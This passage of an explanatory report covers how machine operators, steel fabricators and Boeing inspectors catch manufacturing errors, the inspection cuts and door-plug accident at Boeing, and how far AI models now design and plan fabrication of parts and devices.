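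GE and the union at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, had a long argument about the same question. The company put NC lathe operators in a lower pay grade than operators of ordinary lathes, arguing that the tape had replaced their judgment. The union answered that an operator could still see when a tool was removing too much metal, and could stop and correct it. In January 1965 the plant's workers went on strike for four weeks, and the operators won the higher rate.

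Relations between GE and its machine operators did not improve. GE wanted the machines under tape control 80 percent of the time. Operators who used the override to get a good finish reduced that figure, and supervisors suspected them of slowing down on purpose. The supervisors were sometimes right, since the override also let operators set the pace of their work. One engineer drew up a plan to lock the override, but GE never locked it. "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers," some operators said, and they stopped cleaning the tape readers, helping to diagnose faults and preventing crashes. By the late 1960s, the area with the plant's most advanced machines had its highest scrap rate.

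Poor training, unreliable electronics and high turnover also contributed to the scrap, so it isn't clear how much came from the operators' withdrawal. But the case shows why a company might not know what its operators check. None of this work was in the job description, and management counted it as lost time in its main measurement.

Modern operators may follow each cut less closely. At one shop described in Modern Machine Shop's *Technology Makes People More Significant*, the machinists running an automated cell look after several jobs at once. They can still stop any of the machines, but they can't listen closely to one cut while attending to another.

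### From templates to beam lines

Structural steel went through a similar change, but with different trades. In older shops, a template maker read the shop drawing and drew each piece, or its connections, at full size on wood or heavy paper. A layout worker clamped the template to the steel and punched a mark at the center of every hole. Alternatively, the layout worker measured directly from the drawing and marked the steel with chalk. Other workers then drilled and cut to the marks. Finally, a fitter read the drawing again to position the plates and clips for welding.

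Each of these people had to understand the piece well enough to mark it or put it together. A hole too near the edge of a plate looks wrong at full size. If the same template was used for both halves of a joint, the holes would at least match.

An automated beam line marks and drills beams without a template. Rollers carry the beam past a measuring device, drills bore holes from the top and both sides, and then a saw cuts it to length. The instructions for each piece come from a file that lists its section, its length, and the position and diameter of every hole. The detailer's software can export this file from the fabrication model.

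*Robotic Revelations* (Weisenberger, 2019) reports what fabricators and equipment makers said about automation. Ryan Ayesh of Metal Pros said that a stair stringer, the sloping member that carries the steps, took 75 minutes to lay out and drill by hand and less than 10 on his new line. At Zalk Josephs, an automated system for cleaning, drilling, sawing and moving steel had cut labor per ton by almost 30 percent on average. The equipment maker Voortman said that three operators could run a complete line, including robotic cutting and a robotic welding cell. Voortman sells such lines, and the article doesn't identify a shop that worked this way, but the fabricators' figures also show automation reducing labor.

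None of them gave error rates, but Darren Cook of SteelFab said that a machine that marks the steel for fitters reduces errors by taking out some of "the human element". The machine draws the position of each fitting on the beam, along with part numbers and weld symbols, so the fitter spends less time measuring. This probably does reduce measuring mistakes. But the fitter's measurements were also a second reading of the drawing, and a fitter who follows the machine's marks will put a plate in the wrong place if its position in the model is wrong.

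| Task | Who used to read the drawing | On an automated line |
|---|---|---|
| Planning holes and cuts | Template maker | Software exports a file from the fabrication model |
| Marking the steel | Layout worker | Machine measures the beam and positions its tools |
| Placing plates and clips | Fitter | Fitter follows machine-made marks, or a robot places the parts |
| Checking the finished piece | Fabricator's inspector | Fabricator's inspector |

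Some of the reading no longer done in the plant moved to the office. Greg Rajek of Merrill Steel said that a machine for fitting and welding beams had saved labor in the plant but needed more programming. By 2019 another supplier, AGT Robotics, was selling a system whose software generated the welding programs without human intervention, which would also remove much of that office work.

The machines also need to check for differences in shape that a fitter would have seen. Rolled beams never exactly match the model, because their flanges tilt and their webs sit slightly off center. Voortman said that a welding robot has to detect these differences before it starts, and that laser measurement still had trouble with some steel surfaces.

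A shop can sometimes automate drilling and keep an older check. DeLong's, a fabricator, used to drill undersized holes in its splice plates, lay the pieces out together and enlarge the holes by hand. It now drills full-size holes by machine with the pieces still laid out together, so a bad fit can show up in the shop instead of on site.

The last row of the table has changed less than the others, but the inspector's drawing may now come from the same model as the machine file. Comparing the beam with that drawing will catch a broken drill or a file that somebody forgot to replace after a revision. It could still miss a detailer's mistake, and if the building official has waived outside inspection, the finished beam might leave the shop without anyone comparing it with the engineer's design.

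## How much do human inspectors catch, and what happened when Boeing removed inspections?

Inspectors who compare finished parts with their drawings miss some faults. The more they miss, the less protection a factory loses by removing them. Boeing tried to remove inspectors on a large scale in the late 2010s, and its argument began with an estimate of how much they missed.

### What inspectors find and miss

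In *Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts* (2015), Judi See tested inspectors in the US nuclear weapons program. They examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect and rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, slightly better than an industry average of 80 percent. They also rejected 35 percent of the acceptable parts.

If these inspectors checked 1,000 parts, of which 20 were bad, they would catch 17 of the bad parts and miss three, but they would also reject 343 good ones. Fewer than one in twenty of the rejected parts would actually be bad. A manager who saw this might reasonably tell the inspectors to be less strict. But if they demand stronger evidence before rejecting a part, they will also pass more of the bad ones, unless their tools, lighting or training improve. Inspecting in phases, based on how confident the inspectors were in their judgments, did little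 for overall accuracy when See tried it.

Defects are rarer in most factories than in most experiments, and people miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures that looked a bit like baggage X-rays. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Inspectors may therefore miss a larger share of defects as a factory produces fewer of them.

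Ultrasonic testing of welds also depends on human judgment. A technician can miss about one flaw in eight and still pass the AWS examination mentioned earlier, where everybody knows there are flaws to find. In an international series of trials known as PISC, starting in the 1970s, teams in several countries inspected thick steel plates containing deliberate flaws. The results depended heavily on the procedure, and a standard procedure of the time missed some large flaws that more sensitive ones found.

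Inspectors who use a machine can also miss defects through automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports instead of checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer that warned them of most events but not all. Students with the computer missed about 41 percent of the events it didn't warn them about, while students without it missed about 3 percent of those events. Some students with the computer also followed its advice when the gauges contradicted it.

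Students at a simulator are not trained inspectors, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a factory. But the same thing could easily happen with a camera that circles suspicious spots on a weld. An inspector who used to search all of it might start looking only inside the circles.

### The arithmetic of a second look

A second inspector catches some of what the first one missed. If their misses are independent, the share of parts that leave the shop with a defect is:

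defects escaping = defect rate × first miss rate × second miss rate

This table assumes that 2 percent of parts are defective and that each inspector misses 20 percent of the defects. Every row except the last also assumes that inspectors miss defects independently of one another.

| Inspection | Share of parts escaping with a defect | Bad parts escaping per 10,000 made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 200 |
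| One inspector | 0.4% | 40 |
| Two, with independent misses | 0.08% | 8 |
| Two, if the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 0.24% | 24 |

These figures are illustrative, but the last row is probably more realistic for two people doing the same check. The defects that the first inspector misses tend to be hard to find. The second inspector may also use the same wrong drawing, or look less carefully because someone has already looked.

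Two people can also share a bad habit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) quotes from an early-2024 FAA audit of Boeing. A mechanic took a one-inch piece of a steel ruler out of his wallet to measure a gap on a door. He had used this uncalibrated piece for at least three years and was teaching a trainee to do the same. The quality inspector said he had seen the mechanic measure with it.

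The formula also shows how far the defect rate must fall before a factory can drop the second inspector without letting more defects through. The first inspector's miss rate is the same before and after, so it cancels, and the defect rate must fall to the old rate multiplied by the second inspector's miss rate. If the second inspector misses 60 percent of the defects that reach him, the defect rate must fall by 40 percent, from 2 percent to 1.2 percent. If he misses only 20 percent, it must fall by 80 percent.

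### Boeing's plan

Boeing traditionally had a quality inspector check each of the tens of thousands of jobs that go into an airplane and sign that the mechanic's work was complete and correct. In November 2018 the company told the machinists' union that it planned to remove thousands of these inspections. It called the change Verification Optimization, part of a wider program named Quality Transformation. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Boeing estimated in its presentation that the plan would affect 451 quality jobs in 2019 and potentially a similar number in 2020. Boeing had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area, and about 2,100 would remain if it made both cuts.

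*Boeing revamps quality control* (Dominic Gates, 2019), a Seattle Times report, describes tools that Boeing thought would make many inspections unnecessary. Where the wing of a 787 meets the body, mechanics have to fill small gaps with thin pieces of metal called shims. They used to measure each gap by trial and error with a feeler gauge and write the size in a ledger. The new tool, an electronic ribbon that they slid into the gap, sent measurements at 120 bolts straight to the shop that made the shims. Inspectors at first checked this work on every airplane, then only periodically once the data showed few defects.

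Boeing was also introducing a wrench that recorded the torque on each nut and tracked whether the mechanic had tightened all of them in the right order. Its engineers had redesigned some electrical connectors so that nobody could plug them in wrongly. For some jobs, inspectors would check one in every 100 or 1,000 parts instead of every part.

The vice president of quality, Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, had spent more than 32 years in the car industry, including a period at Toyota in California. He told Gates that Boeing's data showed inspections to be "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects, and that everybody had come to depend on a second person. He wanted the mechanic to take responsibility instead. Another reason, given in internal talking points, was that mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector. Boeing told GeekWire that it would cut second looks only for "stable"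 processes, those with few defects, and would always keep them for critical safety operations.

The 87 percent figure is a weak argument for removing inspectors. If inspectors caught 87 percent of the defects that reached them, the defect rate would have to fall by 87 percent before Boeing could remove them without letting more defects through to the next stage. An internal chart that Gates obtained showed that defects per airplane fell by 20 percent between 2017 and 2018.

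But that 20 percent is an average over all kinds of work, and Boeing meant to remove inspections where defects were already rare. If a job goes wrong once in 100,000 times, removing the inspector would let through ten bad jobs per million instead of about one. A manager could reasonably accept that for a cabin panel, but would need to know that the defect rate was that low.

### Whether the defects had really fallen

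The union and several inspectors did not believe Boeing's data. At a union meeting, inspectors said managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without writing them up. The union's newspaper accused the company of "essentially masking defects" and then using the improved figures to justify dropping inspections. One inspector told Gates that engineers could overrule a defect report if the fault did not affect the part's fit, form or function, so some of his colleagues had stopped recording every defect.

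The number of recorded defects depends on how many defects exist, what share inspectors find, and what share of those they record. If inspectors went from recording 90 percent of what they found to recording 72 percent, the count would fall by 20 percent with no change in the airplanes. Boeing's chart can't show which of these three factors changed.

The union had an interest in saving inspectors' jobs, but the FAA supported part of the complaint. In December 2018 it confirmed a whistleblower's report about the electrical wiring shop in Everett, Washington. After inspectors there gave final acceptance to some wire bundles, other employees reworked them to fix defects without recording the work. Gonzalez-Beltran said these were isolated cases of people not following procedures.

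Boeing also measured mechanics' work without relying on inspectors' reports. Under a system called Process Monitoring, auditors from a separate department watched mechanics do a small random sample of jobs. If the mechanics did enough of these correctly, the remaining jobs could go ahead with fewer inspections. Between October and December 2018, the auditors watched 1,200 of 60,000 jobs on the 747, 767 and 777, according to Gates in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*. All the jobs involved electrical grounding, which lets a lightning strike pass safely through the airframe. The mechanics did 93 percent of the sampled jobs correctly, below the 95 percent Boeing's engineers had required.

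With 1,200 jobs sampled, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the true figure was very likely below 95 percent. If the sample was representative, about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs were wrong. Even a passing result would have allowed up to 3,000 wrong jobs. The mechanics also knew the auditors were watching, so their work might have been better than usual.

Boeing said the audit system had "worked as designed" by finding a problem, and that later checks would correct faults before delivery. It had to bring back inspectors for this kind of job until ten airplanes in a row met the standard. At the build rates of the time, that meant about 60 working days for the 777 and 400 for the 747. The inspectors took the audit's finding as proof that somebody should check each job as it was finished.

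Boeing had a point about the audit, because sampling did show that the process was not good enough. But Boeing relied on later checks to find bad jobs outside the sample, so the case for removing one inspection depended on keeping others.

### The FAA's objections and the return of the inspections

The FAA had objected to changes like these before the union heard about the plan. In 2016 it asked Boeing to correct a policy that let manufacturing technicians accept certain tests they had no authority to accept, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). Boeing blamed unclear wording and promised to fix it. In November 2017 the FAA sent three more letters about inspections.

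In January 2019 Gonzalez-Beltran said the FAA understood and endorsed the new approach. An FAA spokesman said only that the requirements had not changed and that the agency would monitor Boeing's progress. A few months later, after the second fatal 737 MAX crash, Boeing was still moving inspectors to other jobs, although the FAA had not yet approved the plan, according to The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors*.

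Shawn Tully (2024), in *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union*, reported that by the union's count, inspections on each 737 MAX fell from 14,300 to about 11,000 between 2017 and 2019. In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review the cuts and to restore any inspection if the committee could show that removing it had hurt quality. The union also won the right to take objections directly to the FAA. In the second half of 2020, the union filed four complaints covering ten cases in which mechanics' own sign-offs or random sampling had replaced an inspector.

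In May 2021 the FAA found that Boeing had broken the rules in all ten. Some of the mechanics who were now inspecting did not have the right training or certification. The FAA also objected to inspectors relying on information that other people had collected. It wrote that the quality department could not verify the accuracy of results from a functional test it had not witnessed. The same objection would apply to an inspector who approves a file of measurements from a machine without seeing the part.

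Not all FAA officials insisted on a separate inspector. One told accident investigators in 2024 that the agency's message to Boeing had been "we don't care who inspects, we just want it inspected". He complained that the new people were less skilled than the old ones. However, the FAA told Senate staff in a briefing that mechanics in the program had received training equivalent to quality inspectors'.

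According to an undated statement by the union, IAM, Boeing restored inspections on thousands of close-tolerance holes, which mechanics must drill very precisely, and recalled many inspectors it had laid off. The union also complained that mechanics often didn't know Boeing had removed the inspection after their work. That could make the loss of an inspection worse, because a mechanic who expects an inspector to check his work may check it less carefully himself.

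Elizabeth Lund, who later ran quality at Boeing's airplane division, told investigators that the company was "undoing much of what was done there". She did not think Boeing had properly looked at all the risks. By early 2024 the company had about 3,600 inspectors, 20 percent more than its peak before the pandemic.

Boeing kept some self-inspection. The FAA told the Senate subcommittee that the company could assign inspections to production staff after a risk assessment and a second approval. Staff at some Boeing sites in the Seattle area and Salt Lake City were still inspecting their own work in 2024. The FAA acknowledged that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

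It is hard to say how much Boeing's inspection cuts harmed the airplanes. An FAA manager said only that they "could have been impactful" for safety or quality. In the same years, Boeing stopped and restarted 737 production, lost thousands of experienced machinists during the pandemic, and hired many people who had never built an airplane, so a rise in defects could have had several causes.

### The door plug

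On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as the airplane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where an emergency exit can otherwise go. Alaska Airlines had owned the airplane for about three months. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that the four bolts meant to stop the door plug from sliding upward were all missing when the airplane left the factory. The plug moved upward by fractions of an inch on earlier flights and eventually came free. A single bolt would have kept it in place, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*.

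The bolts were in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, but Boeing found five faulty rivets next to the plug, and the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to repair them. On September 6, 2023, a mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit recorded that they had replaced the rivets. A second check, by Boeing's quality staff, caught the error. They wrote that the rivets were "just painted over". Spirit later said the mechanic had confused the airplane with another one. It then claimed that the damage was acceptable, and Boeing rejected the work again.

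Somebody had to take out the bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that an inspector had accepted. This record would have canceled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for putting the plug back and required a quality inspector to sign at the end. On September 17, a manager's discussion with the door team ended with a note that a removal record was needed before any removal.

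Nobody wrote a removal record for the door plug, and by the next morning the plug was open. The one door team member experienced in opening plugs was on leave, and the colleagues on duty had never done it. Somebody closed the plug on the evening of September 19, when no door team member was working. A photograph sent at about 6:39 p.m. shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible locations. None of the employees who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed it.

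A Boeing inspector signed off the rivet job the next day, when wall panels already covered the plug. She told the NTSB that signing off meant confirming that every step on the job record had a signature, and did not involve looking at the airplane. There was no record of the plug's removal, so there was no blank signature line for the bolts.

Boeing's rules for removal records were more than 50 pages long and had been revised 11 times in ten years. They gave more space to when a record was unnecessary than to when to write one. After the accident, the company found records of 62 occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed a plug, all with the right paperwork, but a search of records could hardly find removals that nobody had recorded.

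None of this evidence links the accident to Verification Optimization. In 2023 Boeing still required an inspector to check a plug after someone had opened it. The inspection did not happen because the record was missing, so nobody asked for it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts, and that weak FAA oversight contributed. Its explanation of the missing bolts does not mention the earlier cuts to inspections.

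The inspection cuts could have contributed indirectly to the accident. In 2019 inspectors told Gates that in some areas mechanics could already close up part of an airplane without a final look by an inspector. A routine look behind the wall panels might have revealed the empty bolt holes. But this would link the accident to the cuts only if Boeing had once required such a look at the plug and then dropped the requirement, and nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that it had.

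The accident resembles the wiring case in Everett more closely. In both, people reworked something after an inspector had accepted it and did not record the rework. Hiring more inspectors would not necessarily help, because an inspector who works from a list of jobs will not look at one that is missing from it.

### The case for fewer inspections

Gonzalez-Beltran's ideas had a long history. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, told managers in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to stop depending on mass inspection. By the time an inspector finds a bad part, the factory has already paid to make it. Deming wanted companies to improve the process so that it made fewer bad parts. He also warned that two inspectors could be less reliable than one, because each would count on the other.

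The FAA's 2024 audit found that a mechanic at Boeing could not take a required measurement because of the way the floor was arranged. He marked the job complete anyway, because it "gets checked at the final door check". He had told his managers about the problem, but they had not solved it. Boeing would have done better to change the job so that he could take the measurement than to add another inspector after him.

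Deming wanted to keep some inspection, and he gave a rule for deciding where. Let p be the share of parts that are bad, k₁ the cost of checking one part, and k₂ the cost of letting a bad one through. If the process is steady, the factory should check every part when p is greater than k₁/k₂, and none when p is smaller. If a check costs $2 and a missed defect costs $500, the threshold is 0.4 percent. If the inspector catches only 80 percent of defects, each check is worth less, and the threshold rises to 0.5 percent.

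The same rule supports inspecting anything that could bring down an airplane. If a check costs $10 and a failure would cost $100 million, it is worth checking every part unless fewer than one in ten million is bad. A factory would find it very hard to show that its defect rate was that low.

The usual evidence for building quality into the process comes from the factory that Toyota and General Motors opened together in Fremont, California, in 1984. They took over a closed GM plant with a poor reputation and rehired many of its workers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later counted about 45 assembly defects per 100 cars at Fremont, compared with about 130 at a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. The two plants built different cars under different managers, so fewer inspections can't explain the whole difference. Fremont's workers could also pull a cord to stop the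 line when they saw a problem, so they had more power over quality as well as more responsibility for it.

Airplanes are a harder case because factories make so few of them. To be 95 percent confident that a job goes wrong less than once in 1,000 times, a company needs about 3,000 repetitions without an error. A car plant can reach that number within days or weeks. Renton was building at most 38 airplanes a month in 2023, so a job that mechanics do once per airplane would take more than six years to reach it. Boeing could collect evidence much faster for drilling or shimming, which mechanics repeat many times on each airplane, but not for opening door plugs, which happened on only seven airplanes at Renton between 2021 and September 2023, when mechanics opened the one on the accident airplane.

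From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks in doing the last check before delivery, issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. The FAA reported that over eight months its findings about production quality were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. On July 17, 2026, it announced that Boeing could resume issuing all of them, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026).

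This suggests that an outside signature at the end adds little if the earlier checks are good. It is much weaker evidence about removing those earlier checks, and Boeing had been adding to them since the accident. Boeing told Michigan Public (2025) that it was continuing to strengthen safety and quality, and the NTSB lists some of the changes. The company added inspections at nine critical points in the build. In November 2024 the FAA approved a new inspection of the door plug bolts, and that inspection became part of the airplane's approved design.

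Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the plug. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the new version in 2026, once the FAA had certified it. Short cords will keep the bolts hanging in view when someone removes them. Two extra catches will hold the plug even if all four bolts are missing, and the wall panel will not fit over the plug until a mechanic has engaged the catches. The new design should work even if nobody writes a removal record.

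## How far does AI now run the path from design to fabrication?

Boeing and its union argued over who should check work that people had done. As of late 2026, AI systems can do some of that work, including choosing components, drawing parts and planning how a machine should make them.

The path has five stages: designing the product, detailing each piece, writing the part program, running the machine, and measuring the result so somebody can correct it. A link between two stages is closed if the output of one goes into the next without requiring a human decision.

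### Two companies' electronic devices

OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 2026) describes a test of whether its model GPT-6 Astra could create a physical product without anyone editing the design directly. The announcement also covers mechanical and electrical engineering more broadly. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), lists what the model did.

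Astra worked out the requirements for a small device used to talk to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It designed the device's appearance, its enclosure and the internal structure that holds the components. It also chose the components, laid out a circuit board to fit the space, and produced the user interface and firmware. Two employees finished the design in less than a week as a side project, and a contract manufacturer built a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

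People could still make design decisions without editing anything directly, for example by rejecting one enclosure and asking for another. The two employees presumably told Astra what they wanted and judged what it produced.

The device still needed several rounds of review and revision to get it ready for production. Astra did not consistently respect the manufacturer's production limits, the tolerances or the details that matter in assembly. For example, a model might draw a lid 60.0 millimeters wide for an opening of 60.1 millimeters. The parts fit on the screen, but if the factory can only make each part to within 0.2 millimeters, the lid could be as wide as 60.2 millimeters and the opening as narrow as 59.9, so some lids won't go in.

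凤凰网 doesn't report who did the reviews or how many errors the reviewers found. The manufacturer's staff probably knew the most about the limits that Astra overlooked. If so, they were doing part of a machinist's old job, noticing when the part in a drawing would be hard to make.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) described a similar test. Its model Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. The circuit board company Diode Computers built all three, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). The prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry, though their cases or firmware may have needed changes. This is still a large improvement, since Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board a little over a year earlier.

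Companies are also using these models on products that are harder to make. OpenAI has put circuits that its models optimized into Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI. It is also working with Mazda to apply the models to car design and simulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026). The Mazda project is a research collaboration, so it isn't evidence that AI has designed a car part now on the road.

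### What the CAD scores measure

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model could lay out a circuit board in the design program KiCad and model an automobile transmission in FreeCAD. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) cautioned that the model's real-world performance on such advanced tasks was not yet known. Benchmarks for computer-aided design (CAD) give part of the answer.

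BenchCAD 2.0 tests whether a model can rebuild 3D parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board. Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting. A newer internal OpenAI model averaged 0.875, but the company had shared no details about the model when it published the score.

*BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 0.835 on BenchCAD 2.1 with the company's own tools, up from 0.444 for its predecessor with the same setup. On the benchmark's standard setup, it scored 0.754. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, so these scores don't show which company is ahead. By September, the original BenchCAD was already close to useless for ranking the best models because their scores were approaching 100 percent.

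Fable 5.2 could inspect a layout, detect that it was failing and start over. Stevenson thinks simple brackets, adapters and enclosures will soon be routine for AI, and that the hard part will be explaining what you want and checking whether the result is fit for purpose.

Rebuilding a part from a drawing is close to what a detailer or part programmer does when reading somebody else's design. The benchmark compares each answer with a correct shape, but a designer starting from a requirement has no such reference. A perfect copy of a bad design would also get full marks. The averages don't show whether a model got a few parts badly wrong or many slightly wrong, which matters to a fabricator because a slightly misplaced hole can be as expensive as a missing one.

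### Robots that worked in simulation

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) put AI designs to a harder test by building them. The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave four coding agents a stock of about 3,000 plastic construction parts, with motors and a battery. Two agents ran Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. Each agent could also design one custom part for 3D printing.

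An agent had to produce a robot and a timed motor program that would carry it across an obstacle, such as a wall, a gap or a hanging rope. The researchers set ten obstacles at three levels of difficulty. For each one, the agent could run 30 simulations and, if those failed, 30 more with the printed part.

The first simulator used public data about the parts, along with some estimates. Fifteen early designs passed in the simulator, but none crossed the real obstacle in 44 tries. Tires slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh. In the simulator, a friction pin could resist a twist of 24.5 newton-millimeters, but in a bench test it could resist only 4.5.

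An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator by requesting bench tests, comparing videos of real runs with simulated ones, and adjusting the physics. The new simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including nine of the ten in the validation set. These results somewhat overstate its accuracy because the agent used the validation runs to decide which changes to keep.

New designs were a fairer test. With four agents and ten obstacles, each level had 40 tasks. The paper's percentages imply these results:

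| Level | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 40 | 39 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| 3 (hardest) | 40 | 19 | 8 |

At the hardest level, only one task in five ended with a robot that worked, even though a robot had to get across only once in up to three tries to pass. The simulator also became less reliable as the tasks got harder. About three-quarters of the designs that passed in simulation at level 1 worked in reality, compared with fewer than half at level 3.

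The researchers sent each of the 18 real failures at levels 1 and 2 back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent watched the video and recorded whether it blamed the design, the simulator or the way people had built the robot. It could make a small change to its copy of the simulator, but only if the old design then failed there too. It then redesigned the robot, and people built the new version.

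In one case, a robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but in reality its wheels spun against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulated friction between the plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30 and saw the same failure in simulation. It then switched to "whegs", a cross between wheels and legs, and the new robot got across.

One round of redesign cut the failures from 18 to five and raised the share of simulated passes that worked in reality from 73 to 93 percent. The agents were retrying a course after watching video of their failures on it, so this measures how well they recover from a known failure. It doesn't show that their next new design would be better. The researchers also didn't separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from that of seeing the video.

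People built all 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours including testing and repairs, and judged from the videos which ones had passed. The designs were also awkward to assemble. The median passing robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the passing robot with the fewest pieces for the same task, and parts already in place blocked 20 of the insertions. The agents had no incentive to make assembly easy, so this may not be a lasting weakness. But a company that rewards its AI only for passing a simulation could also get designs that are hard to assemble.

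The agents also had trouble combining requirements. Every agent could cross nine or ten of the ten level-1 obstacles when it designed a separate robot for each obstacle, but no agent could design a single robot that crossed more than six. Designing most real products is more like the single-robot task. A steel connection, for example, has to carry its load, fit between neighboring parts and leave room for a wrench.

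### From structural analysis to shop details

In structural engineering, an agent can use an analysis program the way these agents used their simulator. Ziheng Geng and colleagues described one such system in *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025). One agent extracts the dimensions, supports and materials from a written description. Others work out the geometry, translate it into code for a standard analysis program and add the loads. The system was right more than 80 percent of the time on most of the 20 benchmark problems. Its language model is now well behind the best, so a current system would probably do better.

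These were flat frames that somebody had already described in words. On a real project, much of the engineer's work is deciding how to represent the building. If the description omits a load, the analysis program will calculate the wrong forces. A licensed engineer must still do or supervise the analysis before sealing the design, whether an agent or an employee entered the numbers.

AI also reads framing plans, the floor-by-floor drawings that show each beam and its size. Estimating software such as SketchDeck.ai's uses AI to list the steel in a building from these plans, so that a fabricator can price the job. An estimator can tolerate a few mistakes in the list, because a missed beam makes the bid too low but doesn't put a wrong beam in the building. A list used to order or cut steel would need a much lower error rate.

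Detailing software automated routine work long before language models. Programs such as Tekla Structures apply standard connections by rule, number the pieces and generate drawings and machine files. AI features now help with the drawings. But the detailer still has to decide what to do when a rule doesn't suit a joint, and the engineer and contractor still have to approve the result.

In other industries, software is starting to plan the assembly as well. C-Infinity, a company in Palo Alto, sells a program called AutoAssembler that it says turns a CAD model into a plan ready for the shop floor (interview by Begg, 2026, in *Q&A*). Such a plan would have to account for parts that block the way to other parts, a problem RoboBuilder's builders kept running into.

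### Who writes the part program

AI now writes much of the program for machining some metal parts. CloudNC, a British company, sells CAM Assist, which suggests tools and cutting strategies inside ordinary programming software. The company has advertised that CAM Assist does about 80 percent of the programming for suitable parts. A human programmer does the rest and decides whether to run the finished program. The remaining 20 percent could easily include the most difficult cuts, so CAM Assist may save less than 80 percent of the programming time.

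A language model can also write G-code directly, but it doesn't need to, because ordinary software already calculates toolpaths reliably. In *Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system for a plastic-printing robot arm in which the model leaves those calculations to such software.

The user supplies a 3D model of the part and a request in plain English, such as to print it as fast as possible. A small language model identifies the goal, the settings the user has fixed and those still open. It writes them in a strict format, which a program checks for missing or impossible values. If the formatted request is invalid, the language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. If those fail, the system asks a person instead of inventing a setting.

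Conventional software does the rest. It slices the part into layers, tries different positions on the printing bed and calculates how each joint of the arm would have to move. It rejects any plan the arm can't carry out, then looks among the remaining plans for one with low jerk in the wrist joint. Jerk is how abruptly the acceleration changes. If the request is to save time or material, the software first chooses the internal pattern that is fastest to print or has the shortest printed path.

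In one test, the user asked only for the lowest wrist jerk. The software compared 240 combinations of 16 internal patterns, five orientations and three positions; 239 were possible. The best combination had a maximum jerk of 354 radians per second cubed, 53.5 percent lower than the worst combination's 761.

The worst possible plan is easy to beat. The second-best plan used an ordinary back-and-forth pattern in the same orientation and position as the best plan, and its jerk was only 2 percent higher. A technician who already knew where to put the part would have gained almost nothing from the search over patterns.

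Ge and colleagues also argue that a small change to a part can change the best place to print it. Their software chose different orientations and positions for two versions of a husky's head, one with four layers and one with five. But for the four-layer head, the five-layer head's placement gave almost exactly the same maximum jerk as the one the software chose, and the software rejected it on a tie-breaking rule. The comparison with a third part, an alligator's head, is better evidence that the shape matters.

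The system can send the chosen plan straight to the robot without requiring a person to approve it first. Software can therefore take a written request all the way to a moving machine, at least for small plastic parts in a laboratory. However, the system doesn't fully check for collisions, and its jerk score doesn't measure the quality of the part.

It also doesn't measure how much plastic comes out. While the robot prints, the software records its actual position but only the commanded flow of plastic. If the nozzle clogged, the display could show a complete layer while the robot moved without depositing any plastic, so someone has to look at the part.

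### Robots that weld and assemble steel

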